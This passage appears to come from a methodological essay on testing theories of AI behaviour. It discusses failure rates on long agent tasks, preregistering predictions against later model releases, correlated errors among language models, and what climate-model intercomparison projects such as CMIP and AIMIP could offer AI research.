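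Studies that sort different tasks by length have the same problem as METR's data. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long. A constant hazard predicts 33% on the longer tasks, so this model's hazard seems to rise with length. But average success across all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, well above the predicted 34%, so the average hazard seems to fall. Averaging strong and weak models can make the hazard appear to fall, just as mixing easy and hard tasks can. The longer tasks may also differ from the short ones in difficulty.

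A single hazard rate may be too simple even for one model on one task. Thomas Serval's *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to recognise records they had seen before, process each new one and keep a running count. As the task got longer, the models made more mistakes in recognising records, but they processed new ones about as accurately as before and made no counting errors. The additional mistakes were failing to recognise records seen long before and taking new records for old ones. On this evidence, how the hazard rate changes depends on how much of a task relies on remembering things seen much earlier.

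Zhao's proposed experiment would combine these approaches by cutting a long task at several points and having a model attempt each shortened version many times. If a model completes the first hour of a task 70% of the time and its hazard is constant, it should complete the first two hours 49% of the time. With a falling hazard (k = 0.6) the figure would be 58%, and with a rising one (k = 2) it would be 24%. A strongly rising hazard would be easy to recognise, but distinguishing 58% from 49% would take several hundred attempts at each length. Researchers could spread these attempts over many tasks if they ran each version at least twice. They would also need a way to score unfinished work, and many programming tasks have no natural halfway point.

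## Fixing predictions before the next model exists

Most of the evidence on why agents fail came from results that METR had already published. Anyone who analyses existing results can try several methods and report the one that gives the most favourable result, and readers cannot tell. The registered scaling predictions of 2024 avoided this problem because they concerned models that did not yet exist. Thomas and colleagues turn the same idea into a general procedure, which they tested on 20 models.

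### Why a dated plan is not enough

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if this probability is below 5%. P-hacking means varying the analysis until some version gives a significant result. If there is no real effect, 11 independent attempts have a 43% chance (1 − 0.95¹¹) of producing at least one significant result.

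In *Preregistration Prevalence*, Simonsohn (2023) calls preregistration the best and possibly the only solution to p-hacking. But it offers little protection once a model is public, because a researcher can run the experiment many times and then register the version that worked.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much freedom such a researcher has. Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. Vaccaro tested language models for it in 2,430 ways, varying the model family, the instructions, the question, the size and presentation of the number, and the treatment of extreme answers. The results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Since each extra attempt takes seconds and costs a few cents, a researcher could try many and choose results showing that models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor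 at all or that they do the opposite, and even that three models from different companies agree.

Vaccaro proposes a registration form that asks for the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, and a history of the pilot work, including how many prompts the researcher tried. Readers can then see what the researcher tried before the study, if the researcher describes it honestly. Thomas and colleagues want a safeguard that doesn't depend on honesty about earlier attempts.

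### Waiting for the next release

In one protocol, researchers develop a method on current models and choose a final version. They then register that version and a rule for which future models are eligible. Finally, they run the registered version on the first eligible model released after registration.

The rule must be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families, setting limits on features such as price or benchmark score, and stating what to do if a company launches a new family. In their study, they accepted general-purpose conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and excluded small and specialised versions. If more than half of a model's answers were unusable, they moved on to the next model.

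Someone who registered predictions on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next model on the list. A narrower rule about which models count means a longer wait. If only the six Anthropic models on the list had counted, someone who registered between the first and last of those releases would have waited about 28 days on average.

### Two tasks with known answers

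The researchers tested the protocol on two questions whose answers they knew. In one, models read 100 peer reviews from 2020 and labelled each as written by a human or by AI. The reviews predate widely available language models, so the correct share of AI reviews is zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, and the later day had fewer calories in 49 of the 100 pairs.

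Thomas and colleagues asked each question in 11 configurations, each a combination of a prompt and settings. Some prompts included worked examples or hinted at the answer a dishonest researcher would want, and some gave the model ten items at once. The researchers counted a false effect if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or chose the later day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. For each false effect, they checked whether the same configuration also produced one on the next model that gave usable answers.

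It failed to do so in 17 of 23 cases (74%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) for the diaries. These totals combine 14 models released before the researchers registered their plan on 25 March 2026 and six released afterwards. The registered test compared the last model before that date, GPT-5.4, with the first one after it, Grok 4.20. Seven configurations had produced false effects on GPT-5.4, and six of them did not produce any on Grok 4.20.

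The registered test has two problems, though neither changes its result. The plan's list of existing models omitted GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released shortly before. When the previous model, GPT-5.3 Chat, is the starting point, none of its five false effects carries over to Grok 4.20.

The other problem is that Grok 4.20 was not entirely new. The News International's *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4.2 public beta with rapid learning AI model* (2026) reports that xAI launched a test version in mid-February, more than a month before the registration. OpenRouter's *grok 4.20 beta* gives a release date of 31 March. The later version may have behaved differently, and nothing suggests that the researchers had queried the earlier one. Still, a rule about which models are eligible should state whether a public test version counts as a release. The next model on the list, Claude Opus 4.7, does not have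 this problem. None of GPT-5.4's seven false effects carries over to it.

### How many would have disappeared anyway?

A false effect can fail to reappear because the next model is different, or because false effects are uncommon in any configuration. If only a quarter of all results are false effects, and the two models' results are unrelated, three-quarters of the false effects found on the first model will be missing on the next. The rate at which false effects reappear should therefore be compared with the rate at which they appear in configurations that had not produced one before. Thomas and colleagues ran all 11 configurations on every model and published the results, so anyone can make that comparison.

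| | Diaries | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Usable combinations of model and configuration | 184 | 197 |
| Combinations with a false effect | 44 (24%) | 23 (12%) |
| False effect on the next model, after one on this model | 12 of 44 (27%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| False effect on the next model, after none on this model | 31 of 129 (24%) | 16 of 163 (10%) |

For the diaries, knowing that a configuration produced a false effect on one model barely helps predict whether it will produce one on the next. Configurations that had produced one did so again 27% of the time, compared with 24% for those that had not. The headline figure of 73% therefore mostly reflects how often any configuration produces no false effect. The same applies to the registered test. If each of GPT-5.4's six false effects on the diaries had an independent 24% chance of recurring, at least five would disappear more than half of the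 time.

The 53% threshold is also easy to reach by chance. A fair coin tossed 100 times has a 31% chance of landing heads at least 53 times. Thomas and colleagues deliberately chose a low threshold to detect small shifts, and note that a test at the 5% level would require 59%. Only two of the 184 results reached 59%, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and neither recurred on the next model.

Two of the 11 configurations show how much luck is involved. Both use the same prompt at a temperature of zero, where a model should always choose its most probable next word. They differ only in a setting that excludes improbable words, which should have no effect at that temperature. But their results for the same model differ by two points on average, and for four of the 18 models they fall on opposite sides of the line. None of the five false effects from one configuration recurred, while five of the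 seven from the other did, so a researcher who had tested only one of them would have considered the protocol either perfect or nearly useless.

In the reviews, by contrast, a false effect was more than twice as likely on the next model if the current one had shown it (26% compared with 10%). The numbers are small and several configurations are near copies, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the pattern within companies makes some carry-over plausible. One prompt, which described AI detection as promising and gave rules for unclear cases, produced a false effect on all five OpenAI models from GPT-5 Chat to GPT-5.4 and on no other company's model. In four of those five cases, the next usable model came from another company, so the false effect counted as blocked. If only OpenAI models had been eligible, it would have recurred four times out of five.

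This supports the researchers' advice to make several companies' models eligible. When they calculated results separately by company, at least half of the false effects failed to carry over for every company, though some of these calculations used few models.

### What the protocol does protect against

A better way to measure the benefit is to compare a researcher who searches through the configurations with one who commits to a configuration in advance. For the diaries, at least one of the 11 configurations produced a false effect on 15 of 18 models, so a researcher free to try them all would have found a false effect 83% of the time. A researcher who had committed to a configuration that produced a false effect on the current model would have found one on the next model only 27% of the time. For the reviews, the figures are 63% (12 of 19 models) and 26%.

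The reduction in false effects comes from committing to one configuration. Thomas and colleagues make this point in reply to the objection that a researcher could simply wait and use a newer model. A researcher who waits without committing can search again, and four of the six later models still produced a false effect in at least one configuration. Testing the old model on fresh diaries could also reduce false effects, but readers would have to trust that the researcher had tried only one configuration on them. With a newer model, readers can check from the dates that the researcher committed before it existed.

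Someone could still register all 11 configurations separately and report only the one that worked. On Grok 4.20, three of the 11 produced a false effect for the diaries. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, registration services can make this harder by flagging plans that are too similar and linking related plans registered within days of one another.

The protocol also doesn't rule out false effects that several models share. On the diaries, the prompt with worked examples produced a false effect in eight of 17 models, including models from all four companies. In five of those eight cases, the next model showed it too. Some of this may be luck, but if the examples push most models towards the later day, a new release will seem to confirm a false effect.

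### When the effect belongs to one release

A safeguard against false effects is useful only if it lets real ones through. To check whether this one does, the researchers resampled the diary pairs so that the later day really was lower in 55% to 95% of them. When one model had detected the effect, the next model detected it about as often as the first model did on a second sample.

That test uses the models only to measure effects in the diaries. A theory of AI behaviour is about the models themselves, and a real effect may exist in only one of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI in any of the eight configurations that presented one review at a time. When it received ten at once, it labelled 13%, 13% and 11% as AI in three configurations. These three runs used the same reviews and prompt with different settings, and their similar results are unlikely to be an accident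 of a single run. The next usable model labelled none of the reviews as AI in any of the three configurations.

Thomas and colleagues count these as three false effects that failed to carry over. That is right if the claim is that people used AI to write reviews in 2020. But if the claim is about Sonnet 4.6, the effect appears to be real, and a test on another company's model cannot refute it. Researchers following the protocol would discard a true finding about one release because the next release behaves differently.

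A registration should therefore state which models a theory covers. If the theory covers one snapshot, the researcher should test that snapshot on fresh questions, using a form like Vaccaro's that names the exact version. If it covers a company's line of models, the researcher should test it on that company's next release. A theory about language models in general needs several later models, because even a tendency found in 80% of models will be absent from one release in five. Testing the old snapshot and the new release on the same day would also show whether an effect disappeared between them or had never been reliable.

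### Agreement between models and agreement between readers

If new releases closely resemble the models a theory was built on, even a properly preregistered test adds less evidence than it seems. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, measured this resemblance by having models choose the most important sentences in a document, a task with no right answers. They compared 18 models from 11 companies with people who had highlighted passages in the same 120 web documents for their own purposes.

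Each model ranked every sentence, and the researchers kept the top fifth. For each reader, they drew the same number of sentences at random from those the reader had highlighted, leaving out readers who had highlighted too few. Two sets may overlap just because both contain early or long sentences, so the researchers subtracted the overlap they would expect from position and length alone:

excess agreement = (shared sentences − expected shared sentences) / sentences chosen

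When each model or reader chooses 14 sentences from a 70-sentence document, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 share about 8.7 choices on average. Position and length account for 5.9 of these, so the excess is 2.8 out of 14, or +0.20. Two readers share about 4.1 choices, compared with an expected 3.5, so their excess is only +0.04.

The 18 models form 153 pairs, whose median excess agreement was +0.093, compared with +0.040 for pairs of readers. The strongest models resembled one another most, with a median of +0.164, while the smallest agreed about as much as readers did (+0.041). The resemblance persisted in the 21 pairs whose models differed in company, country, size and policy on publishing weights, which had a median of +0.105.

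The size of the gap between models and readers depends on how the researchers selected the items in each set. A model's set contains its top choices, while a reader's is a random selection from everything they highlighted. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe selected at random for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 too, agreement between the two models fell from +0.203 to +0.122. If agreement for the median pair of models fell by the same proportion, it would be about +0.056, not far above the readers' +0.040. The gap with readers would then be clear for the strongest models but small for typical ones.

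Unlike the readers, the models also received an instruction. Asking one model to predict what a reader would highlight instead reduced its agreement with its own earlier choices to 39% of the usual level, although some of that fall may be because it did the second task less well. The shared instruction may therefore explain a good part of the agreement between models.

Both authors work for Glasp Inc., and one of them operates the highlighting platform. They assume readers seldom see one another's highlights, because the platform hides them by default, but say they cannot verify this from their data. If readers did copy one another, they would agree more than independent readers, and the true gap would be larger than measured.

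### Four predictions about four later models

After finishing the main analysis, Nakayashiki and Watanabe wrote down four predictions and tested them on four more OpenAI models: GPT-5.5 and three variants of GPT-5.6, called Luna, Sol and Terra.

| Prediction | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The new models agree closely with the leading models in the original panel | median of +0.224 over 12 pairs | held |
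| No new model agrees with readers detectably more than readers agree with one another | +0.029 to +0.042, against +0.040 for readers | held |
| The three GPT-5.6 variants agree with one another at +0.250 or more | median of +0.204, highest +0.248 | failed |
| Agreement rises with newer releases | no consistent rise | failed |

The failures are informative because the predictions were specific. The researchers had expected variants from one company to be about as similar as two runs of the same model. Instead, the variants agreed with one another no more than GPT-5.4 agreed with Claude Opus 5, a rival company's model. So on this task, adding another company's model to a panel may provide no more variety than adding another variant from the same company. The fourth prediction covered only a few months of one company's releases, so its failure doesn't rule out a rise over several years.

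The two successes are less impressive. New models that resemble the panel's leading models should agree with them. The prediction about readers would have failed only if a new model had clearly exceeded the human range, which none of the original 18 had done.

This was also not a fully prospective test. The paper describes the four models as released after the analysis, but GPT-5.5 seems to have come out too early. Thomas and colleagues date it to 24 April 2026, a month before Claude Opus 4.8, whereas the original panel already included Claude Opus 5. METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Nakayashiki and Watanabe report that they fixed the predictions before first querying any of the four models. That is better than fitting a theory to known results, but release dates alone cannot confirm it, as they could if the predictions had been made before the models were released.

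### Shared mistakes

When models agree on which sentences matter, the agreement is not necessarily a fault, since they may have detected something that readers missed. Shared wrong answers are a more serious problem, because researchers can mistake them for a general property of AI.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from choosing wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Coming from the same company raised agreement by only 2 to 7 points, after allowing for accuracy and other factors. Accuracy mattered more on the first leaderboard, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones.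 A strong new release from a different company may therefore repeat many of the mistakes of earlier strong models.

Models with different names can also be very similar. On the same leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

Later studies have found the same tendency in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions. The best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. If the models' mistakes had been independent, voting should have cancelled out many of them.

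*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of models, the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but these come from earlier research on different questions. The difference in questions matters because a surprising outcome makes everyone wrong in the same direction, so the correlation depends partly on which events are forecast.

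Multiple-choice tests have a similar difficulty. Two models may choose the same wrong answer because their training was similar, or because that answer would tempt almost anyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a baseline that allows for this. For each pair of models, it takes the questions that at least one got wrong and calculates the share on which both gave the same wrong answer. It then estimates the share expected if the two failed independently, using the other models in the panel to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide.

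Suppose that two models are each wrong 30% of the time, and that when two of the other models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the first two failed independently, both would be wrong in 9% of cases and at least one in 51%. We would then expect them to give the same wrong answer in 0.6 × 9/51, or about 11%, of the cases where at least one is wrong. Only agreement above that level suggests that this pair has something in common that other pairs lack. The comparison cannot detect a mistake common to the whole panel, because the baseline already includes the other models' shared errors.

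### New data that are not fully independent

A model released after a prediction is registered provides new data, but the data are not fully independent if its training recipe resembles that of earlier models. Suppose, as an invented example, that the next release has an 80% chance of showing the predicted effect if the theory is right, and a 25% chance if the original result was an accident of one model. If the effect appears, the odds in favour of the theory over an accident rise by a factor of 0.80/0.25, or 3.2. But if the original result came from a quirk that most current models share, such as a common reaction to a worked example in the prompt, the next release would also have about an 80% chance of showing the effect. A successful prediction would then leave the odds between the theory and the shared quirk roughly unchanged.

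Each further release of the same kind would make an accident less likely but would not help rule out the quirk. To rule it out, the registration could include new wordings or another way to measure the behaviour, chosen so that the theory predicts the same result and the quirk does not. It could also require at least one model with a substantially different training recipe, but such models are hard to find. Nakayashiki and Watanabe planned to include OLMo-3, whose training text is public, to see whether agreement between models would hold with a different source of text. They could not make this comparison because no service offered the model.

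## Climate model intercomparison: what could be borrowed

Preregistration commits a team to its predictions in advance, but it does not make rival predictions comparable. In most of the cases so far, each team chose its own models, questions and scoring rules, so we can rarely say which of two theories did better. Climate scientists had a similar problem in the 1980s, when only scattered projects compared different laboratories' climate models. They have since built a system in which laboratories run the same experiments on rival models and anyone can examine the results.

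A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, and often the ocean, land and ice. It calculates large movements of air and water from physical laws, and uses approximate rules for processes too small to simulate directly, such as cloud formation. Laboratories choose different rules, so each climate model is in effect a theory of how the Earth behaves. In the analogy with AI, a climate model corresponds to a theory of AI behaviour, and the Earth to the AI model.

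An intercomparison for AI would take several theories, for example of why agents fail on long tasks, and use each one to predict the same model's results on the same tasks. This differs from a leaderboard, the usual way to compare AI models, which gives many models the same test. That is like taking the temperature of many planets.

### The same experiments for every climate model

Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut (2020), in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project*, trace model intercomparison to weather forecasting in the 1970s. The first major climate intercomparison, the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, began in 1990. Every group simulated the years 1979 to 1988 with the same solar output, carbon dioxide level, sea surface temperatures and sea ice, and reported its results in the same format. Thirty-one groups, almost the whole field, had taken part by 1995. The Coupled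 Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) followed in 1996, for models that simulate the ocean and atmosphere together.

To enter CMIP's sixth phase, CMIP6, a group had to complete a set of standard experiments, as Hassler, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Systematic benchmarking of climate models*. One is a simulation of the period since 1850, for which every group uses the same record of changes in the atmosphere's composition and in land cover. Small differences in these inputs can alter a simulation considerably, so without a common record nobody could tell whether two simulations differed because of the climate models or because of the inputs. Other experiments are deliberately artificial. In one, carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, and in another it quadruples at once. The results show how strongly each climate model responds to the same change.

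The groups then convert their results to shared variable names, units and file structures, and put them in an archive that has been open to everyone since the third phase. The archive has grown from about 30 terabytes in that phase to more than 15 petabytes now. Most of the people who analyse it did not build any of the climate models.

Shared formats are harder to achieve than they seem. For CMIP6, scientists planned software that would evaluate each simulation automatically as it arrived. Hassler and colleagues report that the automatic evaluation never fully worked because files deviated from the agreed structure, sometimes in ways that seemed trivial.

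### Successes, and a dispute about understanding

CMIP has grown from 21 climate models to more than 100, and its results are central to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Climate models also have a predictive record that few theories of AI behaviour can match. According to Schmidt and Hausfather, in *Hot models and assessed warming*, older climate models have generally projected temperatures well for the years after they were published. Those were prospective tests, but the models succeeded because of their physics and might have done as well without CMIP.

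The project adds comparison, which ought to help scientists find out why climate models succeed or fail. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish between knowing that a climate model passes a test, knowing how its outputs depend on its inputs, and knowing which of its components causes a success or an error. They argue that intercomparison has repeatedly produced the third kind of knowledge, and that this has improved the models.

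Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues are more sceptical. They examined 280 papers from six leading journals, all based on the fifth phase, CMIP5. In 98 of these, the researchers tried to interpret the climate models' results, but none examined the details of the approximate rules that produced them. Most looked only for correlations between outputs. Open access had allowed people to analyse models they knew little about.

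The two papers cite several of the same successes, so they disagree mainly about how common such successes are. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues accept that scientists have traced results to components of a climate model, but usually when a team was studying a single model that it works on. Comparisons of how climate models handle radiation are a rare exception. An open archive therefore seems good for showing that theories differ, but explaining why still takes people who know how each theory works.

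A good match with observations can mislead, because developers adjust their climate models to achieve it. For instance, they can correct the balance of energy entering and leaving the atmosphere by changing how fast ice crystals fall. A model may then match the record because two errors cancel out. The risk is greatest when developers tune a model to the same data that others use to test it.

### What the average hides

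Scientists often summarise CMIP with the multi-model mean, the average of all the climate models' forecasts. This can hide a result on which the models largely agree. For example, many climate models forecast that the subtropics will become drier, but in slightly different places. Suppose three climate models each forecast a 30% fall in rainfall in a different one of three neighbouring regions, and a 10% rise in the other two. The average is a fall of about 3% in every region. Someone who saw only the average would expect little change, although all three models forecast a severe loss of rain somewhere. Similarly, if theories of AI scaling each predicted a sudden jump in ability, but at different scales, their average would rise gradually.

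The plain average also gives every climate model equal weight, even though some match observations better and many share code and ideas. Because of this overlap, the number of models overstates the evidence, as it does when 20 related AI models provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones. Participation is voluntary, so the panel contains whatever laboratories submit rather than a set chosen to cover the range of possible futures, and some scientists treat its spread only as a lower limit on the true uncertainty. Others have proposed weights that reflect both a model's accuracy and its similarity to other models, but Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues describe the wider use of such weights as controversial.

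Theories of AI behaviour can share sources of error without sharing any code. Ord, Hamilton and Zhao all relied on METR's results, so if they had agreed about why agents fail, a flaw in METR's tasks could have misled all three.

### The "hot" climate models

The weakness of the plain average became a practical problem in CMIP6. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5* (Schlund, Lauer and colleagues, 2020) gives a range of 2.1 to 4.7°C for CMIP5 climate models and 1.8 to 5.6°C for CMIP6 models. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), 27% of CMIP6 models are more sensitive than any in CMIP5. Other evidence, including observed warming and past climates, had led the IPCC to a narrower likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. According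 to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, the CMIP6 average shows about 25% faster warming over the past 55 years than was observed.

CMIP6 included more detailed treatments of clouds, and Schlund and colleagues cite research that links the hot climate models' higher sensitivities to changes in how they represent clouds. So a theory can become more detailed, and in some respects more realistic, and still give a worse forecast.

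The IPCC stopped using the plain average of climate models for its main temperature projections. It combined three studies that had weighted the models by their agreement with past temperatures, and added a simpler climate model tuned to the other evidence on sensitivity. This gave 15% to 29% less warming by 2100 than the plain average, depending on emissions, but it helped only researchers who needed global temperatures. For those who study rainfall or regional heat, the Carbon Brief article suggests leaving out models that show less than 1.4°C or more than 2.2°C of warming by the time gradually rising carbon dioxide has doubled. This closely reproduces the IPCC's projections but discards 40% of the models.

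Screening climate models for agreement with past temperatures is sensible for someone who needs a forecast, but those temperatures can then no longer serve as an independent test of the models that remain.

The article's other suggestion is to keep every climate model but ask what the world will be like after 2°C of warming, whenever each model reaches that point, rather than in 2100. A hot model gets there too early but may still describe a 2°C world well. Forecasts about AI often mix the same two questions, when models will reach a given level of capability and how they will behave at that level. Suppose a theory predicts how often models will give in to an insistent user in 2028, and the prediction fails. The theory may be wrong about the behaviour or only about how capable models would be by then. A prediction for models with a 20-hour time horizon, whenever they appear, would separate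 these two errors.

### Relations that weakened in the next generation

Climate scientists have also tried to use the differences between climate models to narrow the forecast. An emergent constraint is a relation, found across climate models, between something scientists can measure now and something they want to predict. In the simplest case it is a straight line:

y = a + bx

Here y is climate sensitivity, and x might be how much less sunlight low clouds reflect when the sea warms. Scientists calculate both for each climate model and fit a line to the results. They then measure x for the real Earth and use the line to estimate y. For example, if the line were y = 1 + 2x and the models' x values ranged from 0.5 to 2, their sensitivities would range from about 2 to 5°C. An observed x of 1 would give an estimate of 3°C.

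This narrows the range more when the climate models lie closer to the line. If the line accounts for a share R² of the variation in sensitivity, the remaining spread is roughly √(1 − R²) times the original. An R² of 0.38 reduces the spread by about a fifth, and an R² of 0.01 reduces it by half a percent.

Schlund and colleagues used the CMIP6 climate models to test 11 published constraints, all of which had been derived without those models. The table shows R² for six of the constraints.

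| What scientists measure | CMIP5 | CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in low clouds' reflectivity as the sea warms | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Year-to-year variation in global temperature | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Error in simulated rainfall over the south-eastern Pacific | 0.33 | below 0.01 |
| Cloud cover in the tropics compared with southern mid-latitudes | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Small-scale mixing of air in the lower atmosphere | 0.13 | 0.12 |
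| Seasonal response of low marine clouds to sea temperature | 0.05 | 0.62 |

Eight of the 11 relations were statistically significant in CMIP5 and five in CMIP6. Only three were significant in both, so five of the original eight lost significance. One of the two that became significant in CMIP6 was the relation with small-scale mixing. Its R² fell slightly, so it probably became significant only because the newer panel was larger.

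The other was the relation with marine clouds, which shows how much the result can depend on the choice of panel. R² was 0.38 for the CMIP5 climate models in the original study, fell to 0.05 when Schlund and colleagues added 11 more from the same generation, and rose to 0.62 in CMIP6, the highest value of all. The relation with tropical and mid-latitude cloud cover, derived in 2008 from the CMIP3 climate models, has a more convincing record. It has since held in two later generations, though less strongly in the second. Schlund and colleagues also report an earlier study by Peter Caldwell and colleagues, which tested five older constraints on CMIP5 and found that only one passed.

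On average, the constraints gave a range for climate sensitivity that was 51% wider in CMIP6 than in CMIP5. This was partly because the relations were weaker, and partly because the new climate models differed more in sensitivity to begin with, so a relation of the same strength left more uncertainty. For example, the relation with small-scale mixing was almost as strong as before, but the range it gave grew by 47%, from ±0.73 to ±1.07°C.

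Some of the original relations may have been accidents. With so many measurable quantities and only a few dozen climate models, some of which share code, a few quantities are bound to correlate by chance. Other relations may have been real but incomplete. CMIP5 models differed mainly in how they treated clouds over subtropical seas, and most constraints concerned those clouds, but some of the differences among CMIP6 models came from clouds over the Southern Ocean. Schlund and colleagues conclude that a constraint should rest on an independently verifiable physical mechanism. A plausible mechanism is not enough, since the original researchers had proposed one for each of the 11 constraints.

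Researchers who predict an AI model's performance from correlations across models run the same risks, because they too have many possible predictors and only a few dozen related cases. Unlike climate models, however, AI models are the objects under study and not theories about them. Ruan and colleagues' test on 20 later models was equivalent to the CMIP6 test, but they waited four months for it instead of several years.

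### AI climate models and the withheld decade

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports the first results of the AI Model Intercomparison Project, which applies this practice to AI systems that simulate the weather and climate. Here the AI systems are the theories, and the Earth is still the object they describe. Each AI climate model had to simulate the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, given the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice. The rules allowed training only on data from 1979 to 2014 and reserved 2015 to 2024 for testing. The data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical weather model.

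The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Google Research, NVIDIA, the ArchesWeather group and teams at the universities of Washington and Maryland submitted eight AI climate models between them. The training data for the Washington entry, DLESyM, ran to June 2016 and so included a year and a half of the test period.

The protocol also banned carbon dioxide as an input. Its concentration rises steadily, so an AI climate model can infer the date from it and learn when each El Niño happened instead of what an El Niño does. A theory of AI behaviour that uses release dates as an input could have the same problem, because a release date can stand in for anything that happened at that time.

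Most of the AI climate models reproduced the average climate more accurately than GFDL-CM4, the one conventional model in the comparison. *Introducing AIMIP* (Henn, 2026) reports that the best ones halved the error for quantities such as air temperature near the surface. The comparison favours the AI models because they were trained on ERA5, the dataset also used for scoring, while GFDL-CM4 was not tuned to it. Most of the AI models also captured the effects of El Niño well.

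As well as checking the withheld decade, the organisers asked for simulations with the sea surface 2°C and 4°C warmer everywhere. The models differed much more in these simulations. No observations exist for such a world, so Henn and colleagues checked whether land warmed more than the sea, as physics-based climate models lead them to expect.

| AI climate model | Warming in 2015–2024 | Land when the sea is warmer |
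|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM, two versions (Google) | close to observed | warms more than the sea |
| DLESyM (Washington) | close to observed | warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather, two versions | close to observed | warms, but no more than the sea |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 (Ai2) | too little | cools |
| cBottle-1.3 (NVIDIA) | too little | cools |
| MD-1.5 (Maryland) | too little | cools |

The three models that underestimated recent warming are the same three that implausibly predicted cooler land beside a warmer sea. So in this small set, errors on the withheld decade helped identify models that would fail under more extreme conditions, though both versions of ArchesWeather did well on the decade and still missed the extra warming of the land.

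The withheld decade is still a weaker test than a forecast. Its weather was public knowledge when the groups built their entries, and several entries are retrained versions of earlier systems, so some design choices may reflect what developers had learned from those years. The organisers also supplied the sea temperatures for the whole period, which contain much of the warming, so the test was of how well the AI climate models predicted the atmosphere given the sea, not how much the planet would warm. The formulas of Ruan and colleagues were similarly conditional because they predicted one benchmark score from several others.

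The protocol banned the use of carbon dioxide to prevent memorising, and this may have made a reasonable design look poor. An earlier version of Ai2's entry used carbon dioxide and captured the warming trend, and Henn and colleagues think the ban probably explains why the later version did not. The paper's lead author both trained Ai2's entry and ran the evaluation of all eight entries, but the entry's poor result makes favouritism unlikely, and anyone can check the public data and code.

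### What would carry over to AI

In the debate over why agents fail, outsiders have used METR's public results as a small archive for proposing theories and correcting them. But each analyst fitted curves differently, so the same model could get very different time horizons. In an intercomparison with a common protocol, organisers would give the proponents of every theory the same results from older models and ask them to predict the same things about a newer one.

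If the protocol asked only for time horizons, theories that assume a constant failure rate would tie with theories that assume a rising one. Asking for several outputs, including success on repeated runs, would help to separate them. It would also make it harder for a theory to score well just because its errors cancel out.

An archive would also outlast the models, so researchers could test new theories on the saved answers of ones that developers had withdrawn.

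AI researchers have some advantages over climate scientists. They can run the same model snapshot hundreds of times and change a single word of the prompt, whereas the Earth has only one history. New releases arrive every few weeks. Most theories of AI behaviour also take little time or computing power to run. A scaling formula takes a moment to calculate, while the simulations for CMIP5 took so much computing power and staff time that they held up other research at the laboratories that ran them.

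The most serious objection to borrowing from climate science is that the Earth obeys fixed laws. If a climate model represents clouds correctly for 1979, it has the right physics for 2024 too. An AI developer, by contrast, can change the causes of a model's behaviour in the next training run without telling anyone, so a theory may be right about every model so far and wrong about the next. Most theories of AI behaviour are also curves fitted to past results, so they resemble the AI climate models more than the physics-based ones. Even with fixed laws, three of the eight AI climate models got the direction of a change wrong once conditions were far enough from their training data.

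Published AI tests can leak into training data, whereas publishing a climate experiment does not change the climate. A protocol for AI would therefore need new questions each time, alongside some old ones.

It would be difficult to give every forecaster the same inputs. CMIP can give every group the same record of carbon dioxide, but the equivalent for a scaling theory is the compute, data and methods used in training, which most frontier developers keep private. Organisers could supply one set of estimates so that predictions did not differ merely because forecasters had guessed the inputs differently. But an error in those estimates would then affect every prediction.

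Many theories, such as the claim that people reward flattery, could not take part in their present form because they make no numerical predictions. Organisers could accept a direction, a range or a ranking instead. The explanations for the reversal in sycophancy would then qualify, because they predict different patterns across wordings. But vague predictions are easier to get right by luck. A random guess about whether a rate will rise or fall has an even chance of being right.

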